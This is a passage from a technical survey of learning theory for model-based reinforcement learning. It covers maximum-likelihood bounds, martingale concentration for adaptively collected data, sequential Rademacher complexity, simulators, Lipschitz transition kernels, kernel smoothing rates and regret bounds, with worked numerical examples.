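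Squared loss is not the only loss for which all $NH$ transitions can count. Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, treat maximum likelihood with $N$ independent trajectories. They first regard each trajectory as a single observation and bound the squared Hellinger distance between the true and fitted distributions of whole trajectories, at a rate of $1/N$. Near the true parameters $\theta^*$, this distance is approximately

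$$\tfrac14(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}\,\mathcal I\,(\theta-\theta^*),$$

where the Fisher information $\mathcal I$ measures how sharply the likelihood of a trajectory responds to the parameters. The information adds up over the steps and typically grows in proportion to $H$. Dividing by it turns the $1/N$ bound into a squared parameter error of order $1/(NH)$.

For example, an episode of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin has a Fisher information of 4,000, so a squared Hellinger distance of 0.1 between trajectory distributions corresponds to an error of only 0.01 in the coin's probability of heads.

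Shekhtman and colleagues do not assume mixing, but they require the class to contain the true model, the likelihood to be smooth, and the trajectories to carry information about every parameter. The quadratic approximation holds only close to the true model. In the locked rooms, a model that is completely wrong about one room is at a squared Hellinger distance of only 0.02 from the true model, since 1% of episodes start there. The bound at rate $1/N$ must fall below 0.02 before it excludes such a model, so when the faster rate begins still depends on the number of episodes.

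### Learning with a simulator

*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) allows arbitrarily strong dependence between states but assumes access to a simulator. A learner sees states $X_1,\dots,X_T$ one at a time and predicts a yes-or-no label for each, such as whether the state gives a reward. One fixed function from a known class determines the labels. The learner can also draw $J$ independent trajectories of unlabelled states from the simulator.

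Let $D$ be the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of states that its functions can label in every possible way. If $P^*$ is the true distribution of the state sequence and $P$ the simulator's, the expected number of mistakes is at most a constant times

$$D\log T+\frac{DT}{J}+D\,\mathrm{KL}(P^*\|P)+\frac{T}{\log(1+J/T)}\,\mathrm{KL}(P^*\|P).$$

With an exact simulator and enough simulated trajectories, only the $D\log T$ term remains, as for independent data. Without a simulator, some simple classes cannot be learned when the sequence may be arbitrary, such as thresholds on a line, which give one label below a cut-off and the other above it.

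An inexact simulator can loosen the bound considerably even when its KL divergence is small. For $T=1{,}000$ and a divergence of 0.1, the last term is 10 with a million simulated trajectories and still 5 with a billion, and Voitovych and colleagues prove that this trade-off is essentially unavoidable. If no function in the class fits the labels, learning can be impossible even with an exact simulator and $D=1$. It becomes possible if the simulator can continue any given sequence of states. The number of mistakes beyond those of the best function is then of order $\sqrt{DT(1+\mathrm{KL}(P^*\|P))}$. For linear systems with no eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value, they construct one such simulator that works for every system whose matrix has bounded entries, so the learner need not know the matrix, and the guarantee does not depend on the mixing time.

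The assumption is strong for an agent that is learning its environment, because a simulator of the states already contains much of what a transition kernel should predict. The result suits an agent that knows how states evolve and must learn which of them give a reward. The result also counts mistakes only on states that the agent visits. If each locked room either always or never gives a reward, a learner that remembers each room's reward makes at most one mistake per room. The simulator can show the learner rooms it has not yet entered, but not their rewards.

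## Policies that depend on earlier data

A learning agent computes the policy for episode $i$ from episodes 1 to $i-1$, so chance events in early episodes determine where it samples later. In the three-state example, an agent that stops trying to advance after three failures in its first episode has a 1/8 chance of ending with an estimated success rate of 0. Otherwise, if it keeps trying, its estimate approaches the true rate of 1/2, so the average estimate over many such agents approaches 7/16.

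The bias arises because the agent divides its successes by a number of attempts that depends on earlier successes. However, if one subtracts 1/2 from each outcome (1 or 0) and adds up the results over all attempts, the sum averages zero whatever rule the agent follows. Bounds for adaptive data use this fact.

### The same rate for finite classes

Fix a model $M$ and a step $h$. When episode $i$ begins, the agent has already settled on $\pi_i$, so its expected loss on the next observation $z_i$ is the risk of $M$ under $d_h^{\pi_i}$. The difference

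$$Y_i=L_{d_h^{\pi_i}}(M)-\ell(M;z_i)$$

averages zero given the earlier episodes, which makes the running sum of the $Y_i$ a martingale.

Hoeffding's inequality comes from a limit on the expected value of $e^{\lambda(Y_1+\dots+Y_N)}$ for positive $\lambda$. For independent episodes this expectation is a product of $N$ factors. For a martingale, the factors come off one at a time, starting with the last. Given the first $N-1$ episodes, $Y_N$ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length $B$, so the expected value of $e^{\lambda Y_N}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2B^2/8}$. This limit is the same for every past, so one can take it outside the expectation and repeat the step for episode $N-1$. The result is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality,

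$$\Pr\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N Y_i\ge\varepsilon\Big)\le \exp\!\big(-2N\varepsilon^2/B^2\big),$$

which is exactly the bound for independent episodes. *Inference of High-dimensional Autoregressive Generalized Linear Models* (2016) quotes a version by van de Geer in which the range may differ from step to step.

A union bound over models and steps again gives the theorem for finite classes. With 1,000 models, 20 steps and 2,000 episodes, a model with an empirical error of 0.10 still has a risk of at most 0.157. But $\bar d_h$ is now random because it averages the policies the agent chose, so the best model under $\bar d_h$ can also depend on the data. To compare the fitted model with the best one, the proof must bound the gap between empirical error and risk in both directions for all models. This raises the bound on the difference between the two models' risks from 0.096 to 0.114.

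Bernstein's inequality is tighter than Hoeffding's when the losses vary little. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (2026) proves a martingale version whose leading term contains the sum of the conditional variances of the $Y_i$ instead of their range. This sum is random because it depends on the agent's policies, so the proof multiplies the failure probability by $\lfloor\log_2N\rfloor+3$, which is 13 for 2,000 episodes. If a single model errs on 1% of transitions under every policy, the gap at 95% confidence is 0.014, compared with 0.030 from Hoeffding's inequality.

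The argument extends to infinite classes with a finite uniform cover, meaning a finite set of models that approximates every member of the class at every state and action. A cover that is accurate only on typical states is not enough, because the agent may steer towards states where the cover is inaccurate. The parameter grid in the earlier 100-parameter example is a uniform cover, so the gap of 0.50 for that class also holds for adaptive data.

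### Binary search for a threshold

Some infinite classes that pose no difficulty with independent data fail completely with adaptive data. Suppose that in each episode the agent picks a position $x$ between 0 and 1, and a fair coin toss, independent of $x$, sets the reward to 1 or 0. Each model in the class predicts a reward of 1 at positions up to its threshold $\theta$ and 0 beyond it. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, every model has a risk of 1/2 under every policy.

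If the agent lists 2,000 different positions in advance, those positions divide the line into 2,001 pieces, and any two thresholds in the same piece make the same predictions at every listed position. The class therefore behaves like a class of 2,001 models. The symmetrisation proof and Massart's lemma then bound the gap between risk and empirical risk by 0.115 at 95% confidence.

Suppose the agent now searches for the edge of the rewarding region. It starts at 1/2, moves right after a reward of 1 and left after a reward of 0, and halves the remaining interval each time. If the first three rewards are 1, 0 and 1, it visits 1/2, 3/4 and 5/8, and every threshold between 5/8 and 3/4 fits all three rewards. However many episodes the agent runs, some threshold fits all the rewards. The best-fitting model therefore always has an empirical risk of 0, but its risk is 1/2, so more data do not narrow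 the gap.

Thresholds have no finite uniform cover, because any two of them disagree completely at the positions between them, however close together they are. Ramps, which fall from 1 to 0 along a slope, do have one. With a slope of 10, moving a ramp by 0.001 changes its predictions by at most 0.01, so 500 ramps cover the class to that accuracy. For 2,000 adaptive episodes and absolute error, the gap is at most 0.07.

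The agent can also detect the failure by testing each model on data that arrive after it chose the model. In the binary search, a model chosen before each coin toss is wrong half the time. The martingale argument needs no complexity term for these models, because each one is fixed before its test observation arrives. With 2,000 episodes, the models' average risk exceeds their average loss by at most 0.027 at 95% confidence.

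Online learning aims to keep that average loss low when a learner must predict each observation before seeing it. According to *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020), some classes are learnable online, but not by always choosing the model that best fits the past data. Ross and Bagnell's method builds on online learning.

### Sequential Rademacher complexity

Swapping an early observation with its ghost would change everything that follows, so the symmetrisation proof for adaptive data starts with the last episode. Given the past, $z_N$ and its ghost have the same distribution, so the proof can multiply their difference by a random sign $\sigma_N$. It then replaces the observation with the worst possible one and moves back to episode $N-1$. The worst observation in a later episode may depend on the signs from earlier episodes, so a binary tree replaces the fixed sample.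 Each node holds an observation, and the signs $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{t-1}$ determine which node is reached at depth $t$.

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, define the sequential Rademacher complexity as the largest value over all such trees of

$$\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N\sigma_t\,\ell\big(M;z_t(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{t-1})\big).$$

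Sequential Rademacher complexity equals the ordinary empirical Rademacher complexity when every node at a given depth of the tree carries the same observation. The two can differ greatly for threshold models. If the tree is a binary-search tree, every sequence of signs is matched by some threshold, so the sequential complexity is 1/2, the largest possible value. With 2,000 fixed positions, the complexity is at most 0.044.

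The expected largest gap between average conditional risk and empirical risk is at most twice the sequential complexity, and a matching lower bound holds for the worst way of generating the data. *Sequential Complexities and Uniform Martingale Laws of Large Numbers* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2013) established that the gap therefore vanishes for every adaptive process exactly when the sequential complexity tends to zero. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) shows that sequential complexity is in some sense the right measure for high-probability statements too.

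For yes-or-no predictions, the Littlestone dimension determines whether a class of models can be learned when the states visited may depend arbitrarily on earlier data. It extends the VC dimension from sets of states to binary trees of states, where each label determines which state comes next. It is the depth of the largest complete tree for which every sequence of labels along a path is matched by some model in the class. Thresholds on the real line have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension.

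This criterion covers the worst adaptive process, so a particular agent may do much better. An agent that explores at random and ignores its rewards does not run a binary search, even if its class contains thresholds.

For finite classes and linear models, the upper bounds on sequential complexity are the same as for independent data. With 2,000 episodes, the bound is 0.042 for 1,000 models with losses between 0 and 1, and $1/\sqrt N=0.022$ for linear predictions with weights and features of length at most 1. The step from predictions to losses can greatly loosen the bound. The contraction inequality of Rakhlin and colleagues multiplies the complexity of the predictions by the slope of the loss and an extra factor of $8\big(1+4\sqrt2\,\log^{3/2}(eN^2)\big)$, which is almost 3,000 for 2,000 episodes. They left open whether the logarithms are necessary. For squared error and linear models,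 one can avoid contraction by expanding the square, since $\langle w,\varphi\rangle^2$ is linear in the products of features. The complexity of the loss is then at most $3/\sqrt N=0.067$.

The martingale laws involve no subsampling, but an agent may keep only a random part of its record. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) studies how well a random subsample represents a stream that an adversary chose. *High-Arity Rademacher Complexity and Uniform Laws of Large Numbers* (2026) extends adversarial laws of large numbers to several independent adversaries.

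### The maximum-likelihood theorem

These bounds require a bounded loss, and their gaps shrink like $1/\sqrt N$. A realisable class allows a faster rate for the log loss, even if the loss is unbounded. Suppose $\mathcal M$ is finite and contains the true kernel $P$, and let $\hat M$ be the model that makes the $N$ next states observed at step $h$ most likely. The theorem in *FLAMBE* says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

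$$\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_h^{\pi_i}}\Big[\mathrm{TV}^2\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),Q_{\hat M}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big]\;\le\;2\log\frac{|\mathcal M|}{\delta},$$

where $Q_M$ is the kernel of model $M$ and the policies may depend on earlier episodes in any way. The right-hand side does not grow with $N$.

The proof starts with a fixed model $M$. Let $X_i(M)=\tfrac12\log(P/Q_M)$ at the $i$-th observed next state, and let $\Delta_i(M)$ be the expected squared Hellinger distance between $P$ and $Q_M$ under $d_h^{\pi_i}$. By the Hellinger identity for the half log-likelihood ratio,

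$$\mathbb E\big[e^{-X_i(M)}\mid\text{past}\big]=1-\tfrac12\Delta_i(M)\le e^{-\Delta_i(M)/2}.$$

Now consider the process

$$U_n(M)=\exp\Big(\tfrac12\sum_{i\le n}\Delta_i(M)-\sum_{i\le n}X_i(M)\Big).$$

Each new episode multiplies it by a factor whose average, given the past, is at most 1. Such a process is called a supermartingale. Since $U_0=1$, the expected value of $U_N(M)$ is at most 1, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds $|\mathcal M|/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/|\mathcal M|$. A union bound covers all models. Taking logarithms then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $M$ in the class,

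$$\sum_{i=1}^N\Delta_i(M)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^N\log\frac{P(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)}{Q_M(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)}+2\log\frac{|\mathcal M|}{\delta}.$$

The first sum on the right is at most zero for $\hat M$, because the true kernel is in the class and $\hat M$ fits the data at least as well as the true kernel does. The squared total variation distance is at most the squared Hellinger distance, which completes the proof.

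*FLAMBE* handles the choice of $\hat M$ differently. Its proof pairs each transition with an imaginary second one, drawn given the same past, and shows that using the data to choose the model adds at most $\log|\mathcal M|$ to the bound.

The supermartingale argument works for each fixed model but not directly for the fitted one. *Value-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Model-based Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs* (2023) shows that, because the agent refits the model after each observation, the highest likelihood ratio in the class is a submartingale, meaning that its expected value given the past never falls. In the binary search, this ratio doubles with every episode. The paper restores a supermartingale by scoring each transition with the model fitted to the earlier transitions.

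Dividing the theorem by $N$ bounds the average squared error under $\bar d_h$ by $2\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)/N$. The average error itself is at most the square root of that. *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the theorem at each of the $H$ steps with a union bound, which replaces $\delta$ by $\delta/H$. For 1,000 models, 20 steps and 95% confidence, the bounds are:

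| Episodes | Average squared total variation | Average total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0129 | 0.114 |
| 8,000 | 0.0032 | 0.057 |
| 32,000 | 0.0008 | 0.028 |

The two rates differ because evidence against a wrong model grows with the square of its error. For a fair coin, a model that gives heads probability 0.6 loses on average about 0.02 in log-likelihood per toss relative to the truth, and one that gives 0.51 loses only 0.0002. A difference of $\log(1{,}000/0.05)=9.9$ therefore takes about 485 tosses to accumulate for the first model and 49,500 for the second, or about a hundred times as many for an error a tenth as large.

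If we apply the theorem to all $NH$ transitions in sequence, each expectation is conditional on the earlier steps of the same episode. The total squared error over 40,000 transitions is then at most 19.8, but this bound covers only the states the agent visited, as in the locked rooms.

### Infinite classes and misspecification

Maximum likelihood can fail on an infinite class even under realisability, when the class contains the true model. For example, the class could consist of the threshold models and the true model, which predicts a fair coin at every position. After a binary search of $N$ episodes, some threshold model gives the observed rewards probability 1, while the true model gives them probability $2^{-N}$, so maximum likelihood picks a threshold model. That model's squared total variation error is 1/4 at every position.

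With a finite number of thresholds, the search must stop. About a million thresholds ($2^{20}$) allow 20 perfect halvings and a total squared error of 5, compared with the theorem's limit of 34. $K$ thresholds allow a total squared error of about $\tfrac14\log_2K$, so the theorem's limit has to grow with $\log|\mathcal M|$.

*Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) handles infinite classes with bracketing numbers. A bracket is a pair of functions $l\le u$ that contains every model whose probabilities lie between them. An ordinary cover may approximate a model by one that gives an observed state probability zero, which makes the log loss infinite. The upper function $u$ avoids this because it gives the observations at least as much likelihood as the model does. Its total mass slightly exceeds 1, but with brackets of width $1/N$ the masses over $N$ episodes multiply to less than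 $e$. The logarithm of the number of brackets then replaces $\log|\mathcal M|$, up to constants and a further $\log N$. The width is measured under the worst policy, so thresholds have no useful finite bracketing number if the agent can go anywhere.

Under misspecification, only one step of the proof fails. The fitted model need no longer be at least as likely as the truth, only as likely as the best model $M^\circ$ in the class. The average squared Hellinger distance is then at most

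$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\frac{P(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)}{Q_{M^\circ}(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)}+\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{|\mathcal M|}{\delta}.$$

The first term levels off near the KL divergence of $M^\circ$, averaged over the agent's policies, instead of shrinking. For a fair coin and two models that assign heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.020, so the bound on total variation levels off at 0.14 when the actual error is 0.10. The gap is mild here, but the term becomes infinite once the agent observes a transition to which $M^\circ$ assigns probability zero.

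The average divergence depends on which states the agent visits, so an adaptive policy that leads it to states where the model class fits badly also raises the limit on the error. The Azuma–Hoeffding bound for a bounded loss does not require realisability. When the class may be wrong, an agent can use that bound by mixing its models with a uniform distribution, but the rate is slower.

### Confidence sets and posterior sampling

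The theorem is most useful for deciding which models an agent should keep considering. For a fixed model, the ratio of its likelihood to the true model's has an expected value of at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no model in a finite class $\mathcal M$ becomes more than $|\mathcal M|/\delta$ times as likely as the true model, however long the agent continues. The set of models whose log-likelihood is within $\beta=\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)$ of the highest then always contains the true model. Combining this likelihood bound with the theorem shows that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every model in the set also has a summed squared error of at most $3\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)$ on past policies. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) states both properties for infinite classes, using bracketing numbers.

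The algorithm of Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues uses this set to explore. Before each round, it finds the model in the set and the policy that together give the highest predicted return. It then runs that policy, or variants of it that explore further, and updates the set. With this optimism, the agent no longer gives up after three failures. Suppose only state 3 gives a reward and the class has 1,000 kernels, so that $\beta=9.9$ at 95% confidence. After three failures, the true kernel is 8 times less likely than one in which advancing never works. This is a difference of 2.1 in log-likelihood, which is less than $\beta$, so the true kernel stays in the set. The agent keeps trying as long as some kernel in the set predicts a reward. It would take 15 failures in a row to exclude the true kernel, which happens with probability 1/32,768.

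A model that is accurate on past policies can still be wrong about the next one. Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues therefore assume an eluder-type condition, which limits how often this can happen. If the true model is in the candidate set, the return predicted by the most optimistic model is at least the best achievable return, so the agent's shortfall is at most the error in that prediction. Over $N$ rounds with one policy each, the total shortfall is of order $H\sqrt{d\beta N}$ up to logarithms, where $d$ measures how many such errors the model class allows. Their method compares the likelihoods of whole trajectories, so it also works when the agent cannot observe the full state. It assumes realisability, and finding the most optimistic model can be very hard.

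*Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) replaces this search with random sampling. The method weights each model by the exponential of a score, which is the model's log-likelihood for the observed next states, minus its squared reward errors, plus a small bonus for the return it predicts. The agent draws a model from these weights and, in the simplest version, follows that model's best policy. Either the policy does well, or it leads to states where the model is wrong, and the new data lower the model's weight. The analysis again controls Hellinger distance and assumes realisability. A "decoupling coefficient" replaces the eluder-type condition by relating a sampled model's error under its own policy to its error on the data.

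In its general form, the algorithm uses one transition per episode, at a randomly chosen step. For problems where the agent can follow the sampled model's policy, the algorithm can use all $H$ transitions, which improves the dependence on $H$.

Hellinger distance gives sharper value estimates than total variation when outcomes vary little. *Instance-Dependent Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses a lemma that bounds the difference between two expected values, up to constants, by the standard deviation times the Hellinger distance, plus the squared Hellinger distance. If values between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the Hellinger distance is 0.1, this bound is of order 0.015, while total variation alone would give 0.1. Wang (2025), in *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision Making*,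 obtains guarantees of this kind for standard model-based methods that improve when the environment is nearly deterministic.

### Information-theoretic bounds

The complexity terms so far depend only on the class, so they are the same for every learner that uses it. Information-theoretic bounds instead depend on how much a particular learner's output reveals about its data. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) extends them to adaptive data. In each round, the environment generates a pair of observations, and a fair coin $U_i$ determines which one the learner sees. The other serves as a ghost sample. Each pair arises only after the history that the earlier coins produced, so the environment can respond to what the learner did. In the version for independent data, all the pairs exist from the start.

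Let $\ell_i$ be the updated model's loss on the first member of the pair, and let $G_i$ stand for the learner's history together with both members. For losses between 0 and 1, the average difference between the loss on the ghosts and the loss on the observations that the learner saw is at most

$$\frac2N\sum_{i=1}^N\sqrt{2\,I(\ell_i;U_i\mid G_i)}.$$

The mutual information $I$ is zero if the loss reveals nothing about the coin and $\log2\approx0.69$ if it reveals the coin completely. For a bound of 0.1, $I$ can be at most about 0.001 for each loss.

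In the binary search with random rewards, the two rewards in a pair differ half the time, and the updated threshold always agrees with the reward the agent saw. The information is then 0.35 per round and the bound is 1.7, which is too large to be useful, but the true difference is also large, at 1/2.

Futami and Fujisawa study a threshold learner that does better than the binary search. It draws new positions at random between zero and its current estimate of the threshold, so its data are adaptive. Its class has infinite Littlestone dimension, but the information summed over $N$ rounds grows only like $\log N$, and a Bernstein-type version of their theorem gives a gap of order $(\log N)/N$. A worst-case bound based on sequential Rademacher complexity is the same for this learner as for the binary search.

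They also analyse bandits, which are problems with a single state and $K$ actions. If the best action beats every other by at least $\Delta$, the total regret over $N$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{KN\log K/\Delta}$. Earlier analyses of the same type of algorithm gave regret of order $K^{1/3}N^{2/3}$. The improvement requires the agent to know $\Delta$ when it sets its exploration rate.

Unlike the maximum-likelihood theorem, these bounds do not require the model class to contain the true model. However, they hold only on average over data sets. They also require a bounded loss, so they do not cover a kernel trained on the raw log loss. Futami and Fujisawa list reinforcement learning as an open problem.

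## Smoothness assumptions on the transition kernel

The finite-class bounds and the maximum-likelihood theorem do not require nearby states to have similar transitions. For example, each candidate model may place a wall at a different position and be discontinuous there. For a parametric class covered by a grid, the loss must vary smoothly with the parameters, but it may be discontinuous in the state.

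Without a list of candidate models or a trusted formula for the transitions, an agent in a continuous state space can only learn about a new state from the states around it. This works if nearby states lead to similar outcomes.

### Lipschitz transition kernels

Let $\rho$ be a distance between state-action pairs, equal to the distance between the states plus the distance between the actions. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that there are constants $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_p$ such that, for all pairs $x=(s,a)$ and $x'=(s',a')$,

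$$|r(x)-r(x')|\le\lambda_r\,\rho(x,x'),\qquad W_1\big(P(\cdot\mid x),P(\cdot\mid x')\big)\le\lambda_p\,\rho(x,x').$$

The second condition is that the transition kernel is Lipschitz in Wasserstein-1 distance. If the starting point moves by some distance, the distribution of the next state moves by at most $\lambda_p$ times that distance.

A cart on a track one metre long moves from position $s$ to exactly $0.9s+0.1a$ when it takes action $a$, so its kernel is Lipschitz in Wasserstein-1 distance with constant 0.9. A model that always predicts a position 0.001 too far to the right has a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.001 from the truth, but a total variation distance of 1, the same as if it put the cart at the wrong end of the track. Similarly, two carts that start 0.001 apart and take the same action end up 0.0009 apart, but the total variation distance between their next-state distributions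 is 1. As Domingues and colleagues point out, a deterministic system can therefore be Lipschitz in Wasserstein distance but not in total variation.

A small Wasserstein error is harmless only if values change gradually between states. If a value function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, replacing $P$ by $Q$ changes its expected value by at most $L\,W_1(P,Q)$. Domingues and colleagues show that the optimal values have this property, with a constant that one can compute backwards from the last step:

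$$L_h=\lambda_r+\lambda_pL_{h+1},\qquad L_{H+1}=0.$$

For the cart with $\lambda_r=1$ and $H=20$, the constant is at most 8.8, so the model's error changes the expected value of the next state by less than 0.009. The bound from total variation is 20, the whole range of values. But the 0.009 bound covers only the optimal values. If a policy switches abruptly between actions at some position, its value function can jump there even in a smooth environment.

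Smoothness also limits how wrong a model with a small average error can be at any one point. If the learned model is Lipschitz as well as the true kernel, its Wasserstein error changes between two points by at most the sum of the two Lipschitz constants times the distance between the points, so a large error at one point implies substantial errors nearby. If both constants are 1 and the agent visits a unit interval evenly, an error of $\varepsilon$ at any point implies an average error of at least $\varepsilon^2/4$. An average error of 0.0001 therefore rules out errors above 0.02 anywhere on the interval. Without smoothness, a model with the same average error could be wrong by the full length of the interval on a ten-thousandth of it. In ten dimensions, the same argument limits the error only to the order of $0.0001^{1/11}\approx0.43$.

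### Similar assumptions

Several other assumptions have similar names, and results that need one of them may not hold under another.

| Assumption | What varies smoothly | Deterministic motion allowed? | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz transition kernel | The next-state distribution, as the state and action change | Yes | Kernel smoothing |
| Smooth density | The density at each fixed next state, as the state and action change | No | Polynomial features |
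| RKHS with bounded norm | The same density, within a known space of functions | No | Regression in that space |
| Lipschitz learned model | The model's own predictions | Yes | Multi-step prediction error |
| Smooth visitation | The visitation distribution, as the policy changes | Yes | Moving to a new policy |

On a bounded state space, a density that is Lipschitz in the state and action implies a Lipschitz kernel. The converse fails for the cart, because its next-state distribution is a point mass, which has no density. Maran, Metelli and colleagues make this point about deterministic systems in general in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning in Smooth MDPs* (2024). Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 would give the cart a smooth density, but the density's slope could reach about 240,000 per metre of travel, while the Wasserstein constant would still be 0.9.

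A Lipschitz learned model is a choice by the designer, who can limit the size of a network's weights whatever the environment is like. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error of such a model after $n$ steps of a fixed action sequence. If its one-step Wasserstein error is at most $\Delta$ at every state and action, the $n$-step error is at most

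$$\Delta\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\bar K^{\,i},$$

where $\bar K$ is the smaller of the model's and the environment's Lipschitz constants. With $\Delta=0.001$ and 100 steps, this is 0.01 for $\bar K=0.9$ and 0.1 for $\bar K=1$. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents the constraint as a way to control compounding error.

The constraint forces prediction errors when the environment is less smooth than the model. If two states one unit apart lead to states 1.1 units apart, a model with constant 0.9 can place its predictions at most 0.9 apart. Its error is therefore at least 0.1 for one of the two states, so $\Delta$ cannot be 0.001. The bound also requires accuracy at every state, whereas the generalisation theorem controls only the average error over visited states.

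### The rate of kernel smoothing

A smoothing kernel, which is unrelated to the transition kernel, weights data by distance. In the simplest case, the agent divides the state-action space into cells and estimates the mean outcome in each cell by averaging the outcomes it has recorded there. Suppose this mean, such as the mean reward or the expected value of the next state, changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the outcomes have standard deviation $\sigma$, and $n$ transitions are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional unit cube.

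With cells of side $b$, any two points in a cell differ by at most $b$ in each coordinate. If we measure distance by the largest such difference, the average in a cell has a bias of at most $Lb$. Each cell contains about $nb^d$ transitions, so the random error is about $\sigma/\sqrt{nb^d}$. The total error is at most about

$$Lb+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{nb^d}}.$$

Larger cells increase the bias and reduce the noise. The two terms are equal when

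$$b=\Big(\frac{\sigma}{L}\Big)^{2/(d+2)}n^{-1/(d+2)},$$

which makes the total error $2Lb$. It therefore shrinks like $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, and halving it takes $2^{d+2}$ times as much data. For $L=1$ and $\sigma=1/2$, an error of 0.1 requires cells of side 0.05 with 100 transitions in each:

| Dimensions | Transitions for an error of 0.1 | Factor to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 8 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 16 |
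| 5 | 320 million | 128 |
| 10 | $10^{15}$ | 4,096 |

For a correct parametric model with a fixed number of parameters, halving the error takes only four times as much data in any dimension.

The relevant dimension is the covering dimension, which can be smaller than the number of coordinates. It is the smallest $d$ for which about $b^{-d}$ balls of radius $b$ cover the space. If a robot arm has ten joint angles but they are confined to a two-dimensional surface, $d$ is 2. A finite set of actions does not increase $d$.

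Domingues and colleagues use weights that fall gradually with distance, for example along a Gaussian curve. To predict what follows $(s,a)$, their model puts a point mass on every next state recorded so far, weighted by how close its starting pair was to $(s,a)$. If the real distribution is continuous, the total variation between it and this estimate is 1 however much data the agent collects, so the analysis has to work with expected values of Lipschitz functions. For the optimal value function $V^*$ at the next step, the error is at most of the order of

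$$\frac{H}{\sqrt{C(s,a)}}+\frac{\beta H}{C(s,a)}+L_1b,$$

up to logarithms. Here $C(s,a)$ is the sum of the weights, which acts as a count of visits, plus a small constant $\beta$ that keeps it above zero. The first term is noise and the last is bias, as in the calculation with cells.

### Regret bounds

Regret is the total amount by which an agent's expected returns over $N$ episodes fall short of the best policy's. Domingues and colleagues add the error bound above to the predicted values as a bonus, so that poorly explored regions look attractive, and follow the policy that looks best. If $\mathcal C_b$ and $\tilde{\mathcal C}_b$ are the numbers of balls of radius $b$ that cover the state-action space and the state space, the regret is of order

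$$H^2\sqrt{\mathcal C_bN}+L_1HNb+H^3\,\mathcal C_b\,\tilde{\mathcal C}_b$$

up to logarithms. With $b=N^{-1/(2d+1)}$, they obtain $H^3N^{2d/(2d+1)}$, where $d$ is the covering dimension of the state-action space and the constant $L_1$ no longer appears explicitly.

The third term makes this rate worse than that of smoothing. The agent plans with estimated values that come from the same data as its model, so the model must be accurate for every Lipschitz value function at once. The logarithm of the number of distinguishable such functions grows like the number of balls needed to cover the state space.

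*Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels*, by Long, Li and Wu (2026), reduces the first and third terms to $\sqrt{H^3N\mathcal C_b}$ and $H^2\mathcal C_b\tilde{\mathcal C}_b$. With $d_S$ for the dimension of the state space, the resulting regret is of order

$$H^{1+\frac1{d+2}}\,N^{\frac{d+d_S}{d+d_S+1}}.$$

The table compares the bounds for two-dimensional states and finitely many actions, so $d=d_S=2$. The last column gives the number of episodes needed for the average shortfall to drop to 10% of the maximum return when $H=20$. It ignores constants and logarithms, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

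| Result | Regret | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Domingues and colleagues | $H^3N^{4/5}$ | $10^{18}$ |
| Long, Li and Wu | $H^{5/4}N^{4/5}$ | 4 million |
| Model-free methods | $H^{5/2}N^{3/4}$ | $6\times10^{11}$ |

Long and colleagues attribute the improvement from $H^3$ to $H^{5/4}$ to a sharper bonus, which removes a factor of $H$, and to a bandwidth that depends on $H$ as well as $N$, which removes the remaining factor of $H^{3/4}$.

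No algorithm can guarantee a total shortfall that grows more slowly than $N^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ on every Lipschitz problem. This corresponds to an average shortfall of $N^{-1/(d+2)}$, which is again the smoothing rate. The model-free methods, which learn values without a model, match this dependence on $N$. Both smoothing methods match it when $d=1$, but when $d=d_S=10$ their average shortfall shrinks only like $N^{-1/21}$, so halving it takes about two million times as many episodes, compared with 4,096 times as many at the optimal rate. AdaMB, a model-based method that refines its cells as it learns, also has a better exponent in $N$ than Long and colleagues' when the state space has more than two dimensions. *Policy Zooming* (2024) describes related methods whose rates depend on a "zooming dimension", which can be smaller than $d$ because it counts only the near-optimal part of the space.

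Domingues and colleagues left open whether the gap between model-based and model-free bounds comes from the algorithm or the analysis. Their experiment suggests that the bounds do not reliably predict which method learns faster. In a two-room environment with continuous positions, their model-based method collected more reward over 50,000 episodes than the model-free methods they tested. It learned even faster with a distance that treated corresponding points in the two rooms as the same.

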